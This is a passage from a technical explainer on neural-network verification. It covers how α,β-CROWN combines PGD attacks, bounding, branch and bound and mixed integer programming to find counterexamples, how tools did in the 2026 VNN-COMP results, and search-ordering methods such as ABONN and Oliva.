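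More splitting can even make the list longer. With δ = 0.09, repeated halving soon discards everything outside the interval from 0.49 to 0.51, but no number of splits removes that interval. After ten rounds, 22 of 1,024 pieces remain. After twenty rounds, 20,972 remain, and the verifier is no closer to an answer even though it has proved about 98% of the region safe.

From the bounds alone, such a search is also hard to distinguish from a slow proof. If the lowest bound has risen from −0.41 to −0.01 and is hardly moving, the minimum could be −0.01, or it could be slightly above 0 with a small relaxation gap still to close.

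### A search for a counterexample can stop early

SAT queries do have the advantage that the search can stop at the first counterexample it finds, whereas a proof has to deal with every subdomain. Bunel and colleagues' algorithm ends as soon as it finds a point in any subproblem where the network's value is below 0.

The network with 20 inputs shows how large the advantage can be. With Δ = 2.1, the proof takes 2,097,151 bounds, counting those for subdomains that the verifier later splits. With Δ = 1.99, the property fails. If the verifier follows a single path and halves a different input each time, then after 20 splits and 41 bounds it reaches a box whose linear bound is lowest where every input is 0.5. Testing that point gives f = −0.01. Any path works, because all of the final boxes share that corner. But a verifier that finished each level of the tree before starting the next would compute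 more than a million bounds before it reached the same box.

So branch and bound is not necessarily slower on SAT queries than on UNSAT ones. But a direct attack, such as the gradient attack PGD, often finds a counterexample with less computation because it doesn't need to compute bounds and can spend all its time testing points. Li and colleagues run PGD before they compute any bounds.

The network with 20 inputs is an exception. The gradient with respect to an input is zero unless that input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and a random starting point has all 20 inputs in that range with probability 0.2^20, about 1 in 10^14. From almost any other start, at least one input never moves into its dip, so the attack fails. The bounds work better here because halving an input's range directs the candidate to the bottom of the dip, even though the gradient is zero over most of that range.

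## How does α,β-CROWN find the counterexamples it reports?

α,β-CROWN usually starts looking for a counterexample before it has computed a single bound. It first attacks the network with PGD, turns to bounding if the attack fails, and can go on attacking while it splits the region. For smaller networks it can also pass the query to a mixed integer solver.

### The stages of a run

Li and colleagues describe the pipeline they typically follow for control problems:

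1. PGD starts from a large batch of points in the region and tries to lower f from each of them. If it reaches a point where f is 0 or less, the tool returns "falsified" and stops.
2. If the attack fails, the tool computes one lower bound for the whole region. A bound above 0 gives the answer "verified". Otherwise the tool keeps the intermediate bounds for the next stage.
3. Branch and bound splits the input box. The tool bounds f on each subdomain and also looks for counterexamples there. If time runs out first, the answer is "unknown".

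Running the attack first makes sense because no bounding is needed if it finds a counterexample, and a failed attack usually takes little time. Li and colleagues add that users can combine verifiers and falsifiers in other orders.

### How PGD works

Each PGD run begins at a random point x⁰ in the region and repeats the step

xᵏ⁺¹ = P(xᵏ − η · sign ∇f(xᵏ)).

The gradient ∇f lists the slope of f with respect to each input, and sign replaces each slope with 1, −1 or 0. The step size is η. The projection P moves a point that has left the region to the nearest point in it. For a box, P resets each input that has crossed a limit to that limit.

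Suppose two inputs range from 0 to 1, the current point is (0.95, 0.3), the gradient is (−2, 0.1) and η is 0.1. The step leads to (1.05, 0.2), and the projection moves this to (1, 0.2). Before the projection, the step changes both inputs by 0.1, although one slope is 20 times as steep as the other. De Palma and colleagues describe PGD in this form, except that their attack increases a training loss instead of lowering a function f.

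A run ends when it finds a counterexample or uses up its steps. A restart is another run from a new random point. The runs are independent, so a GPU can carry out many at once.

MathWorks offers a MATLAB interface to α,β-CROWN, and its *networkVerificationOptions* documentation lists default settings for the PGD attack. PGD runs before the bounding, with 64 restarts of 100 steps each, or at most 6,400 gradient calculations. The step size starts at one eighth of each input's range and shrinks by 1% per step. Users can also choose variants of PGD that diversify the network's outputs, or turn the attack off.

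Users can adjust these defaults for particular networks. For example, MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* reproduces the settings that the tool's developers chose for the collision-avoidance networks.

| Setting | Default in the MATLAB interface | Developers' setting for ACAS Xu |
|---|---|---|
| Position of PGD | before | after |
| Restarts | 64 | 10,000 |
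| Bound before any splitting | on | off |
| PGD during input splitting | in effect off | starts after 80 seconds |

MathWorks lists the last default, the waiting time, as "108 seconds". This is probably a misprint of 10⁸ seconds, or more than three years, since other limits in the same list also appear to have lost their superscripts. zhouxingshi's *GenBaB / ml4acopf /config.yaml*, a settings file for a benchmark on electric power flow, uses 100 restarts. A user who keeps the defaults may therefore run a much weaker search for counterexamples than the developers do.

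### Why it works well on most image classifiers

The attack can change hundreds of pixels in an image, and their small effects add up. Suppose f is roughly linear near a 784-pixel image and its slope has size 0.05 for every pixel. Changing one pixel by 0.03 lowers f by at most 0.0015, but changing all of them by 0.03, each in the direction that lowers f, lowers it by about 1.18. The signs of the gradient give that direction for every pixel at once, so PGD can achieve most of this decrease in a few steps.

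On the network that Salman and colleagues' exact solver settled completely, PGD missed about 7% of the images that had a violation within the tolerance. That network was small and its training favored tight bounds, so the figure is only a rough guide to how much PGD misses on other networks.

*IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2022) reports results for larger networks on CIFAR-10. With a tolerance of 2/255, the networks classified 78.19% of images correctly on average. After an attack closely related to PGD, 66.39% were still correct, and branch and bound proved 61.97% safe. The attack therefore found counterexamples for 11.80% of the images and missed at most another 4.42%, so it succeeded on at least about 73% of the correctly classified images that had a counterexample.

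### Where it fails

The example network with δ = 0.09 has a counterexample at x = 0.5, but its gradient is zero below 0.4 and above 0.6. A uniform random start falls in one of these flat regions with probability 0.8, and PGD then never moves. With ten restarts, the probability that at least one starts between 0.4 and 0.6 is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. With 64 restarts, the probability that none starts there is less than one in a million.

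Many restarts help much less when several inputs have to be right at the same time. In a ten-input version of the earlier 20-input network, a random start has every input in its dip with probability 0.2¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 million. The chance that at least one of 64 restarts does is about 1 in 150,000, and 10,000 restarts raise it only to about 1 in 1,000.

Starting in the dip is not always enough either, because the counterexamples in the one-input network occupy only the interval from 0.49 to 0.51. With a fixed step of 0.125, one eighth of the range, a run starting at 0.48 jumps to 0.605 and gets stuck on the flat part. A run starting at 0.46 alternates forever between 0.46 and 0.585. If the step shrinks by 1% each time, this second run drifts inward and reaches the interval after 66 steps. With a fixed step of 0.01, it would reach the interval in three steps.

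But smaller steps can also jump over the counterexamples if the interval containing them is small enough. With δ = 0.099, the counterexamples lie between 0.499 and 0.501, and a run that starts at 0.455 with steps of 0.01 ends up alternating between 0.495 and 0.505. Following the gradient can also lead to a local minimum where f is still positive, even though there is a counterexample elsewhere.

Networks that compute discrete logic are particularly hard to attack. In the 3-SAT construction of Katz and colleagues, a clause is computed as 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃). This already equals 1 when all three inputs are 1/3, so an attack can satisfy the clause without making any of its literals true. Sälzer and Lange's device rules out such values, but its gradient only pushes each input toward 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, which doesn't help the attack find a combination that satisfies all the clauses.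 If that push dominates the gradient and only one of the 2²⁰ combinations of 20 inputs is a counterexample, each run amounts to a random guess with about a one-in-a-million chance of success.

### Attacks inside subdomains

Li and colleagues continue the search during branch and bound because counterexamples may be easier to find in a smaller region. The effect can be large, as the ten-input network shows. If its constant is 0.99, its minimum is −0.01. Halving each input's range three times produces subdomains that include the box where every input lies between 0.375 and 0.5.

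In this box, each input starts on the slope of its dip with probability 0.8, so all ten do with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 1 in 9. From such a start, PGD pushes every input upward until the projection stops it at 0.5, where f is −0.01. Reaching this box takes 30 splits along a single path, but they raise the chance that a start succeeds from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 9.

The bounds help by ruling out regions where an attack would fail. If any input's range in a subdomain excludes that input's dip, f is at least 0.09 throughout the subdomain, and the verifier can discard it once its bound is tight enough. The subdomains that remain contain the dips of all ten inputs.

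Testing the candidate point from the linear bound would give the same counterexample in this network, because 0.5 is a corner of the box. An attack also works when the lowest point is in the interior, where testing corners can keep missing it.

Attacks take GPU time away from computing bounds. On an UNSAT query, every attack fails, so attacking thousands of subdomains delays the proof. This may be why the ACAS Xu settings start PGD during input splitting only after 80 seconds, when the verifier has probably finished the easy proofs.

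### Mixed integer programming for smaller networks

In their description in Ladner and colleagues, the developers say that the tool also uses a mixed integer programming (MIP) formulation for smaller networks. It describes every ReLU exactly. For an unstable ReLU with input z between l and u, output y and on/off variable s, the constraints are:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ us, y ≤ z − l(1 − s).

The second and fourth inequalities force y = z when s = 1, and the first and third force y = 0 when s = 0. Any solution therefore matches an actual run of the network, up to the solver's numerical tolerance, and its input is a counterexample if f is 0 or less.

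In the example network with δ = 0.09, the solver finds the counterexample at x = 0.5 directly once the first ReLU is set active and the other two inactive. It doesn't depend on a good starting point, and the flat parts of f don't hinder it. If no counterexample exists, the same solver can prove that.

α-CROWN supplies the limits l and u. Tighter limits bring the relaxed problems closer to the exact one, and every ReLU that they show to be stable no longer needs a variable s. The number of combinations can still grow exponentially. Zhang, in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*, also notes that solving the MIP directly can be quite slow, since it gets no GPU acceleration and does not use information from cheap attacks. He presents a different method, BaB-Attack, which combines attacks with branch and bound and is now part of α,β-CROWN.

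### Checking the point

The final test of a point is to run the network on it, whatever method suggested it. The attack may use different software and hardware from the reference run, so the two values of f can differ slightly. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues tightened the competition's check. The input must now lie in the specified region with no tolerance, and the organizers compute the output themselves in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime.

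If the output misses the violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the organizers do not penalize the tool, but they also do not use its point to refute another tool's UNSAT result. For example, with δ = 0.10005, f never falls below 0.00005, so the correct answer is UNSAT. A tool that submitted x = 0.5 would avoid a penalty, but its point would not count against a tool that proved UNSAT.

### How OVAL divides the work

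De Palma and colleagues used OVAL, another branch-and-bound framework, for the CIFAR-10 proofs in their 2022 paper. They took its bounds from β-CROWN and its intermediate bounds from α-CROWN, so the proofs use much the same mathematics as those of α,β-CROWN. To look for counterexamples, they repeatedly ran an attack called MI-FGSM on each property with various settings. Each property had a limit of 1,800 seconds, and the search stopped earlier if it seemed likely to time out.

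MI-FGSM (momentum iterative fast gradient sign method) also takes steps of a fixed size in each input, but it chooses the direction from a running total of past gradients instead of the current gradient alone. The running total can carry the search past a small bump or across a short flat stretch. It would not help a search that starts at x = 0.2 on the example network, because there is no past gradient to carry forward. A search that started at 0.48 and overshot to 0.605 could even keep moving away from the dip.

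In their 2023 paper, De Palma and colleagues describe the same division for branch and bound in general, with incomplete verifiers supplying the lower bounds and adversarial attacks supplying the upper bounds. The lower bounds could also guide the attacks, if an attack started from a subdomain's candidate point. In the ten-input network, a random start has almost no chance of succeeding, whereas the candidate point moves toward the bottom of each dip as the boxes shrink. α,β-CROWN can't guide its initial PGD attack this way because it hasn't computed any bounds yet.

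The training method in the 2022 paper also treats proving and disproving differently. It adds a term that keeps the relaxations tight, but drops it for any training image on which an attack succeeds. De Palma and colleagues reason that tight relaxations matter when a property holds, whereas disproving one typically means finding a counterexample by attack.

### Which component deserves the credit?

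When the first PGD run finds a counterexample, the bounding plays no part in the result. In a small demonstration, MathWorks tested a digit classifier on 20 images, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.01. Branch and bound was off, CROWN supplied the bounds, and PGD had 100 restarts. The tool verified 4 images, found violations for 13 and left 3 undecided. CROWN's lower bounds can explain the 4 proofs but not the 13 violations, so PGD must have found those. Twenty images are far too few to measure the tool's general performance, and a more robustly trained network would probably have given more proofs and fewer violations.

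When the tool finds a counterexample during branch and bound, it is harder to tell which components were responsible. The bounds may have ruled out most of the region or supplied the candidate point, with the attack making the last few steps. In the ten-input network, PGD alone would almost certainly fail, and a lower bound alone could never return SAT. Since the result "falsified" does not show which combination was responsible, a fair test would have to run the same queries with the attacks, the candidate points and the MIP solver switched off in turn.

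Without any of the three, α,β-CROWN could return SAT only after proving that f is 0 or less throughout some subdomain, and it would time out on nearly every false property. The bounding procedure by itself is therefore weak at finding counterexamples. The complete tool can be as strong on SAT queries as its attacks, whose success depends heavily on the network and on settings such as the number of restarts.

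## What do the 2026 competition results show about proofs and counterexamples?

VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, gives every tool the same queries and counts proofs and counterexamples separately. One 2026 entrant, SuperSimple, runs PGD and then CROWN but never splits a region, so comparing it with α,β-CROWN gives a rough idea of what branch and bound and stronger attacks add. α,β-CROWN produced the most proofs and the most counterexamples in the main track, and SuperSimple came much closer to it on counterexamples than on proofs.

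### Rules and scoring

The organizers ran all thirteen tools on rented Amazon machines of equal cost, using the settings each team supplied. α,β-CROWN ran on a machine with 32 virtual CPUs and a GPU with 24 GB of memory. Teams could instead choose a machine with 64 virtual CPUs and no GPU, as SuperSimple's developer did.

A benchmark is a set of related queries, which the competition calls instances. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances in total, and at least half of the participants had voted for each benchmark. Another six benchmarks formed an extended track. The time limit was 20 seconds for a small sentence classifier, 116 seconds for a collision-avoidance network, and longer for some others.

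A tool earns 10 points for each proof or valid counterexample, with no bonus for speed. It gets nothing for an unanswered query and loses 150 points for an incorrect answer. The organizers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, and add up the results. The smallest regular benchmark, with 12 instances, therefore counts as much as the largest, with 1,080.

### The totals

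Ladner and colleagues report these results for the regular track, where the highest possible score was 2,400. The table leaves out seven tools.

| Tool | UNSAT | SAT | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 1,725.5 |
| n2v | 632 | 1,045 | 984.5 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 665.3 |

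The runner-up, Vibecheck, found only 35 fewer proofs and 21 fewer counterexamples than α,β-CROWN. Developers at Stony Brook University built the new verifier over two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines several known techniques, including α-CROWN-style slope optimization, mixed integer programming and branch and bound on a GPU.

The number of proofs varied much more between tools than the number of counterexamples. The seventh-highest SAT count was 998, or 84% of the highest, while the seventh-highest UNSAT count was 878, or 44% of the highest. n2v ranked fourth for counterexamples and tenth for proofs. The counts vary partly because some tools entered only some of the benchmarks, but most SAT queries seem to have been solvable by many tools.

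Nobody knows the correct answer to every query, so the totals give only a lower limit on the success rate for each type of query. α,β-CROWN failed to give a correct answer to 209 of the 3,373 queries. If all 209 had counterexamples, the tool would have found counterexamples for 1,182 of 1,391 SAT queries, or 85%. If all 209 were UNSAT, it would have proved 90% of the true properties. Both figures assume that its accepted UNSAT verdicts are correct. They rule out a serious weakness on SAT queries, at least for this selection of benchmarks.

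α,β-CROWN also answered all 245 queries in the extended track, 154 of them with SAT. Vibecheck reported 155. On at least one query about adaptive cruise control, the two tools gave opposite answers and neither lost points, which the rules allow if a counterexample is valid only within the rounding tolerance.

### A lead that came largely from counterexamples

α,β-CROWN finished 65.4 points ahead of Vibecheck in the regular track, and 38.9 of those points came from a single benchmark, traffic sign recognition. It has 45 queries about three networks, with tolerances from 1 to 15. No tool proved any of the properties. α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, Vibecheck 22 and PyRAT one.

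These networks are unusual because a sign function binarizes their intermediate values to +1 or −1. The function's gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, so plain PGD has no gradient to indicate how to change the input. α,β-CROWN probably used a modified attack or another kind of search here, but we can't tell which from the results because the competition records only the verdict and the time.

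Whatever the method was, a tool that was poor at finding counterexamples could not have won this benchmark. Without the benchmark, α,β-CROWN would still have finished first, but its lead would have shrunk to 26.5 points.

### SuperSimple as a comparison

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, one of the competition's organizers, wrote SuperSimple as a baseline. It looks for a counterexample with PGD. If that fails, it computes bounds with CROWN and then α-CROWN, using the same auto_LiRPA library as α,β-CROWN. If the bounds are still too loose to prove the property, it returns "unknown".

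Both tools have results for 16 regular benchmarks. The table lists their correct answers, with totals summed across the individual benchmarks.

| Benchmark | SAT, α,β-CROWN | SAT, SuperSimple | UNSAT, α,β-CROWN | UNSAT, SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 662 | 662 | 418 | 161 |
| CORA (small images) | 127 | 126 | 25 | 21 |
| sat_relu (logic formulas) | 50 | 34 | 50 | 31 |
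| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 47 | 38 | 139 | 54 |
| soundnessbench (hidden counterexamples) | 45 | 0 | 14 | 11 |
| TinyImageNet (images) | 38 | 35 | 139 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 33 | 33 | 127 | 0 |
| malbeware (malware detection) | 29 | 29 | 121 | 120 |
| relusplitter (altered networks) | 24 | 24 | 96 | 28 |
| Certified training (images) | 11 | 11 | 27 | 0 |
| dist_shift (distorted digits) | 8 | 8 | 64 | 53 |
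| cersyve (control) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| ml4acopf (electric power flow) | 6 | 0 | 62 | 17 |
| linearizenn (aircraft taxiing) | 1 | 1 | 59 | 14 |
| nn4sys (computer systems) | 0 | 0 | 194 | 26 |
| yolo (object detection) | 0 | 0 | 66 | 8 |
| Total | 1,087 | 1,007 | 1,607 | 544 |

SuperSimple found 93% as many counterexamples (SAT results) as α,β-CROWN but only 34% as many proofs (UNSAT results), as one might expect of a tool that runs attacks but does not split problems into subproblems.

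safeNLP supplies 662 of the SAT answers, more than all the other benchmarks together, so it is worth checking how much the percentages depend on it and on other choices. The next table recalculates them from the same results.

| Benchmarks included | SuperSimple's SAT count relative to α,β-CROWN's | Same for UNSAT |
|---|---|---|
| The 16 shared benchmarks | 93% | 34% |
| Without safeNLP | 81% | 32% |
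| Without soundnessbench and sat_relu | 98% | 33% |
| Without benchmarks proposed by the α,β-CROWN team | 97% | 47% |
| Average over benchmarks, each weighted equally | 81% | 37% |
| All 24 regular benchmarks | 85% | 27% |

The figures vary, but SuperSimple is much closer on SAT in every row. The last row counts a missing result as zero, which may be too harsh. For example, SuperSimple has no result on a benchmark about the remaining life of aircraft parts, but seven tools solved all 62 instances, so a technical problem seems more likely than a limit of the method.

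The tools also differ in more than branch and bound. α,β-CROWN had a GPU and SuperSimple did not, so SuperSimple may have missed some proofs that α-CROWN would have finished in time on a GPU. α,β-CROWN also has cutting planes, a mixed integer solver and different attack settings. The 34% therefore does not measure the share of proofs that would remain with branch and bound switched off.

### The same function with looser bounds

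The relusplitter benchmark comes closest to a controlled comparison. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University took queries from older benchmarks and rewrote the networks so that stable ReLUs became unstable. Each rewritten network computes the same function as the original, so it has the same counterexamples, but its bounds are usually looser, as they were when the example network gained a pair of cancelling ReLUs.

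SuperSimple found all 24 counterexamples in this benchmark but only 28 of the 96 proofs, whereas α,β-CROWN solved all 120 queries. The benchmark includes both original and rewritten networks, and the results do not separate them, so it is unclear how many of SuperSimple's 68 missing proofs are due to the rewriting.

### The 80 missing counterexamples

SuperSimple reported 80 fewer counterexamples than α,β-CROWN. Two synthetic benchmarks account for 61 of that difference, including 45 from soundnessbench. The α,β-CROWN team designed some soundnessbench queries so that standard attacks would miss the counterexamples. SuperSimple found none of the counterexamples in this benchmark, and two other complete tools, PyRAT and NeuralSAT, found 7 and 13. Only α,β-CROWN, with 45, and Vibecheck, with 39, found most of them. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark, which gave its tool an advantage that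 Vibecheck did not have.

The other synthetic benchmark, sat_relu, encodes random 3-SAT formulas as networks, much as in the hardness proof described at the start. Half of the 100 formulas can be satisfied. Such networks can be hard for gradient attacks, and SuperSimple found 16 fewer counterexamples than α,β-CROWN. But the organizers also marked 14 of SuperSimple's answers as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. If these were SAT verdicts whose inputs narrowly failed the check, PGD actually found only two fewer counterexamples than α,β-CROWN.

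The other tools' results make that reading plausible. n2v proved none of the 50 unsatisfiable cases but found all 50 counterexamples. SobolBox, which only samples and optimizes and cannot give a sound proof, found 49. For networks with binary inputs, it rounds its sample points to 0 or 1, which avoids the misleading values in between. This benchmark therefore provides little evidence about whether finding the counterexamples requires branch and bound.

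The collision-avoidance networks account for another nine. α,β-CROWN took 0.31 to 0.47 seconds on each of the first six SAT queries in the organizers' list, not counting startup. SuperSimple missed three of these six, which α,β-CROWN solved in 0.31, 0.36 and 0.47 seconds. α,β-CROWN's proofs for neighboring queries typically took 1.5 to 2.5 seconds.

Such short times suggest that α,β-CROWN found these counterexamples in an initial attack, before it had done much splitting. The developers' settings for ACAS Xu, as MathWorks reproduces them, use 10,000 restarts, so SuperSimple may have missed the three queries because its attack was smaller. SobolBox, which doesn't use the networks' gradients in its sampling stage, found 42 of the 47 counterexamples in this benchmark, four more than SuperSimple.

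Six more come from the benchmark on electric power flow. Its creators chose the perturbation sizes by testing whether a simple PGD attack could easily find a violation, and they report that the final queries withstand this attack. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT still found six counterexamples each, and SobolBox found three, so passing one PGD attack was poor evidence that these properties held.

The remaining four come from TinyImageNet and CORA. Of the 80 missing answers, 51 come from soundnessbench and the power-flow benchmark, whose creators deliberately made simple attacks less effective. On ordinary image and text classifiers, SuperSimple's attack found nearly every counterexample that α,β-CROWN found.

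### How the benchmark authors' choices affect the counts

On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, both tools found 33 counterexamples, but α,β-CROWN proved 127 properties and SuperSimple proved none. The α,β-CROWN team had made the benchmark harder by removing every query that plain CROWN could verify. SuperSimple could therefore prove a property only if α-CROWN succeeded where CROWN had failed, and it had to do this on a CPU within 100 seconds. These conditions weaken the result as evidence that branch and bound matters for proofs but not for counterexamples.

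The team selected the SAT queries differently, keeping a small proportion of queries with known adversarial examples, about 18%, so that the benchmark could expose false proofs. These counterexamples were already known, which may explain why so many tools found them. n2v found 32 counterexamples and proved no properties, while Bright, a new GPU tool that uses branch and bound, found 33 and proved 89 properties. TinyImageNet, which the team filtered similarly, shows the same pattern.

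For the vision transformer benchmark, the α,β-CROWN team removed queries before the competition if PGD could find a counterexample with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, or if a CROWN-like method could easily prove them. α,β-CROWN then reported 123 proofs and no counterexamples on the remaining 200 queries. The lack of counterexamples reflects how the team selected the queries, so it doesn't show that the tool cannot find adversarial examples for transformers.

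The choice of queries can also favor SAT results. Four tools found counterexamples for all 50 queries in an extended benchmark on monotonicity. The overall ratio of 1,982 proofs to 1,182 counterexamples therefore depends heavily on which queries people submitted, and it does not measure how good α,β-CROWN is at each task. Comparing tools on the same benchmark avoids part of this problem, but it does not remove the effect of filtering out queries that only one of the methods could solve.

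On some benchmarks, SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN performed almost equally well. On malbeware, SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 queries and α,β-CROWN solved all 150. On CORA, SuperSimple solved 147 of 180 and α,β-CROWN solved 152. One purpose of SuperSimple is to identify benchmarks that have become too easy, and these two look like candidates, although each tool left at least 28 CORA queries unsolved.

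### The 2025 competition

α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. Kaulen and colleagues describe the same scoring as in 2026: 10 points for either kind of correct answer, a 150-point penalty, and no time bonus, which earlier competitions had awarded. The repeated first place suggests that the 2026 result was not due to one unusual set of benchmarks.

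The 2025 competition was smaller, with seven tools in the final ranking, and did not include Vibecheck or SuperSimple. SobolBox took part and came last, but nobody entered a tool that combined PGD with a single round of bounding, so the 2025 ranking gives no comparable estimate of what that simple combination could achieve. The counts of SAT answers from the two years are not directly comparable either, because the organizers changed the benchmarks and tightened the check on counterexamples.

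NeuralSAT's drop from second to fourth place also shows how much the ranking can depend on penalties. In 2026, 86 of its answers on safeNLP were marked incorrect, which reduced its score there to zero. With the same correct answers and no penalties on that benchmark, it would have scored about 89 points and finished just ahead of PyRAT.

### Branch and bound before GPU attacks

The competition tests whole tools, so it cannot show how well branch and bound finds counterexamples without a strong initial attack. Bunel and colleagues' experiments come closer to testing this. Their verifiers always split the subdomain with the lowest bound first, and looked for counterexamples by evaluating the network at the linear program's solution or at randomly sampled points. Each run used one CPU core and was limited to two hours, or one hour for the larger image networks.

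One of the main competitors to branch and bound was the mixed integer solver MIPplanet, which also stops as soon as it finds a negative output. Each method was timed on how long it took to prove or disprove a property. On 1,000 robustness queries for an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, branch and bound with the BaBSR heuristic clearly outperformed MIPplanet. On a smaller network with 1,226 ReLUs, BaBSR did better on easy queries, but MIPplanet was slightly ahead on the hardest ones.

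MIPplanet won on TwinStream, a set of 81 synthetic queries that are all UNSAT, meaning they have no counterexamples. The TwinStream networks also have strongly correlated ReLUs within each layer. Bunel and colleagues explain that BaBSR scores each ReLU as if splitting it left the others unchanged, which is a poor assumption for such networks. The correlations alone could therefore explain the result, so it doesn't establish that branch and bound succeeded elsewhere because it found counterexamples and stopped early.

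In another experiment, Bunel and colleagues varied the margin directly, from −10,000 to 10,000. For branch and bound and the other solvers, queries with a large margin were easy whether the property was true or false, and queries with a margin close to 0 were much harder. They advise caution in generalizing from this data set, which contains only 27 networks.

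## Can branch and bound be made to search for counterexamples, and does that slow the proofs?

Branch and bound can search for counterexamples by first splitting the subdomains that seem most likely to contain one. This barely slows a proof if the verifier still splits each subdomain in the same way, because the order matters only for SAT queries, where finding a counterexample ends the search early. Splitting different ReLUs or spending time on attacks, however, can slow a proof.

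### Why the order is almost free

If the choice of the next ReLU depends only on the subdomain being split, the subdomain gets the same bound and the same split whenever the verifier reaches it. On an UNSAT query, the verifier must split every subdomain whose bound is not above 0, so it builds the same tree whatever order it visits them in.

For instance, in the earlier proof for the example network with δ = 0.15 and the old intermediate bounds, the verifier first splits on ReLU(x − 0.4). It can start with either half, but it has to split both, so it computes seven bounds in either order.

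On a SAT query, the order in which subproblems are split can matter. In the two-input network of Zhang and colleagues, the first split gives bounds of −2 and −1.8, and splitting the −2 half once more reveals the real counterexample. A verifier that works through the tree level by level computes seven bounds, while one that splits the −2 half first can stop after five. If the counterexample had been in the other half, splitting the −2 half first would have saved nothing.

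Memory use does depend on the search order. A search that finishes each level before starting the next may have to store about a million subdomains at depth 20, while one that follows a single path to its end stores about 20. The argument above fails if subdomains share information. BICCOS, for example, turns solved subdomains into cuts for the rest of the search, so a different order can produce different cuts and different bounds.

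The order of subdomains may also matter little on a GPU, because the verifier can bound many of them in parallel. A balanced tree with 1,023 nodes has 512 subdomains on its last level, and Wang and colleagues used batches of up to 4,096, enough to bound that whole level at once.

### Changing the splits

A different splitting rule can make the proof itself longer. Suppose a verifier searching for counterexamples splits ReLU(x − 0.5) first in the example network, because f is lowest at x = 0.5. With δ = 0.15 and the old intermediate bounds, both halves have a bound of −0.35, which is no improvement. Even with the best later splits, the proof now takes 11 bounds instead of seven.

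This is why most methods that direct the search toward counterexamples don't change the rule for choosing which ReLU to split. They rank the subdomains that the usual rule produces, or divide the query in some other way before the search begins.

### Starting with the likeliest wrong label

A robustness query for a digit classifier contains nine smaller queries, one for each wrong digit. *Eager Falsification for Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2021) proposed solving these from most to least likely to fail. The verifier stops as soon as it finds a counterexample.

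To rank the labels, the method computes a range for every label's score over the whole region. If the correct label's score is at least l and a wrong label's score is at most u, the wrong label has an "affinity" of u − l. When u is below l, the wrong label can never outscore the correct one, and the method discards it without calling the verifier. In one of the paper's examples, the correct label's score lies between 1 and 14, and the three wrong labels have upper limits of 24, 0 and 8. The method discards the second because 0 is below 1. The first and third have affinities of 23 and 7, so the verifier tries the first and then the third.

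The ranking of wrong digits can change with the tolerance. For one image of a 7, a tolerance of 5 gave the ranking 3, 9, 2, and the other wrong digits were impossible. The digit 9 came first at a tolerance of 7, where seven wrong digits were possible. At a tolerance of 3, the list was empty, which already proves robustness.

Guo and colleagues added the method to four older verifiers and tested it on eight MNIST networks, using the first 100 test images. The largest speedup they reported was 218×, with DeepZ on a convolutional network at a tolerance of 5. DeepZ took 2,362 seconds alone and 0.2 seconds with the method, plus 10.5 seconds for sorting. All 100 images were robust in that test, so there were no counterexamples to find early, and the speedup came from discarding labels to prove robustness faster.

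Neurify, another of the four, already discards impossible labels, so Guo and colleagues attribute its gain of at most 4.55× purely to the sorting. That gain is the better estimate of what sorting alone can achieve.

At large tolerances the method had little effect. On one convolutional network at a tolerance of 25, it discarded almost nothing, and the sorting made DeepZ about 3% slower. This suggests that ordering adds little time when it doesn't help.

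Labels nearer the top of the list were generally more likely to have a counterexample, but in one case the fourth label had counterexamples more often than the first. Guo and colleagues attribute this to loose ranges, which can also make a safe subdomain look suspicious.

### Following the suspicious subdomains

Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, apply the same idea inside the search tree. Their method, ABONN, gives each unresolved subdomain the score

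λ · (number of splits)/K + (1 − λ) · (bound)/(lowest bound),

where K is the number of ReLUs in the network and λ is 0.5 by default. A subdomain proved safe scores −∞, and one with a confirmed counterexample scores +∞.

In practice, this score depends mostly on the bound. On a network with 6,756 ReLUs, ten more splits add only 0.0007 to the score, while the bound can add up to 0.5.

ABONN does not simply take the highest score. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique that also gives neglected branches a chance in case the scores are misleading. Starting at the top of the tree, it repeatedly moves to the child with the larger value of

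R + 0.2 · √(2 ln N / n),

where R is the highest score found below the child, n is the number of nodes in the child's part of the tree, and N is the same number for the parent. Suppose one child has R = 0.5 and 15 nodes, and the other has R = 0.4 and 3 nodes, so that N is 19. The values are about 0.63 and 0.68, and ABONN continues with the second child although it looks less suspicious.

Zhang and colleagues use the same score in their method, Oliva, which has two versions. The greedy version always moves to the child with the higher score. The other is based on simulated annealing, an optimization technique that makes many random moves at first and fewer later. It picks a child at random with probability exp(−d/T), where d is the difference between the two children's scores, and otherwise picks the higher-scoring child. T starts at 1 and shrinks by 1% per round. For d = 0.1, the lower-scoring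 child has a 45% chance of being picked at the start and about a 7% chance after 300 rounds.

Both papers report tests on two MNIST networks and three CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query on a machine with eight CPU cores. The baseline was branch and bound that visits subdomains level by level, with the same bounds and rule for choosing ReLUs. The table gives the total number of queries solved across the five networks.

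| Verifier | ABONN study, 552 queries | Oliva study, 690 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Level-by-level baseline | 230 | 276 |
| α,β-CROWN | 249 | 307 |
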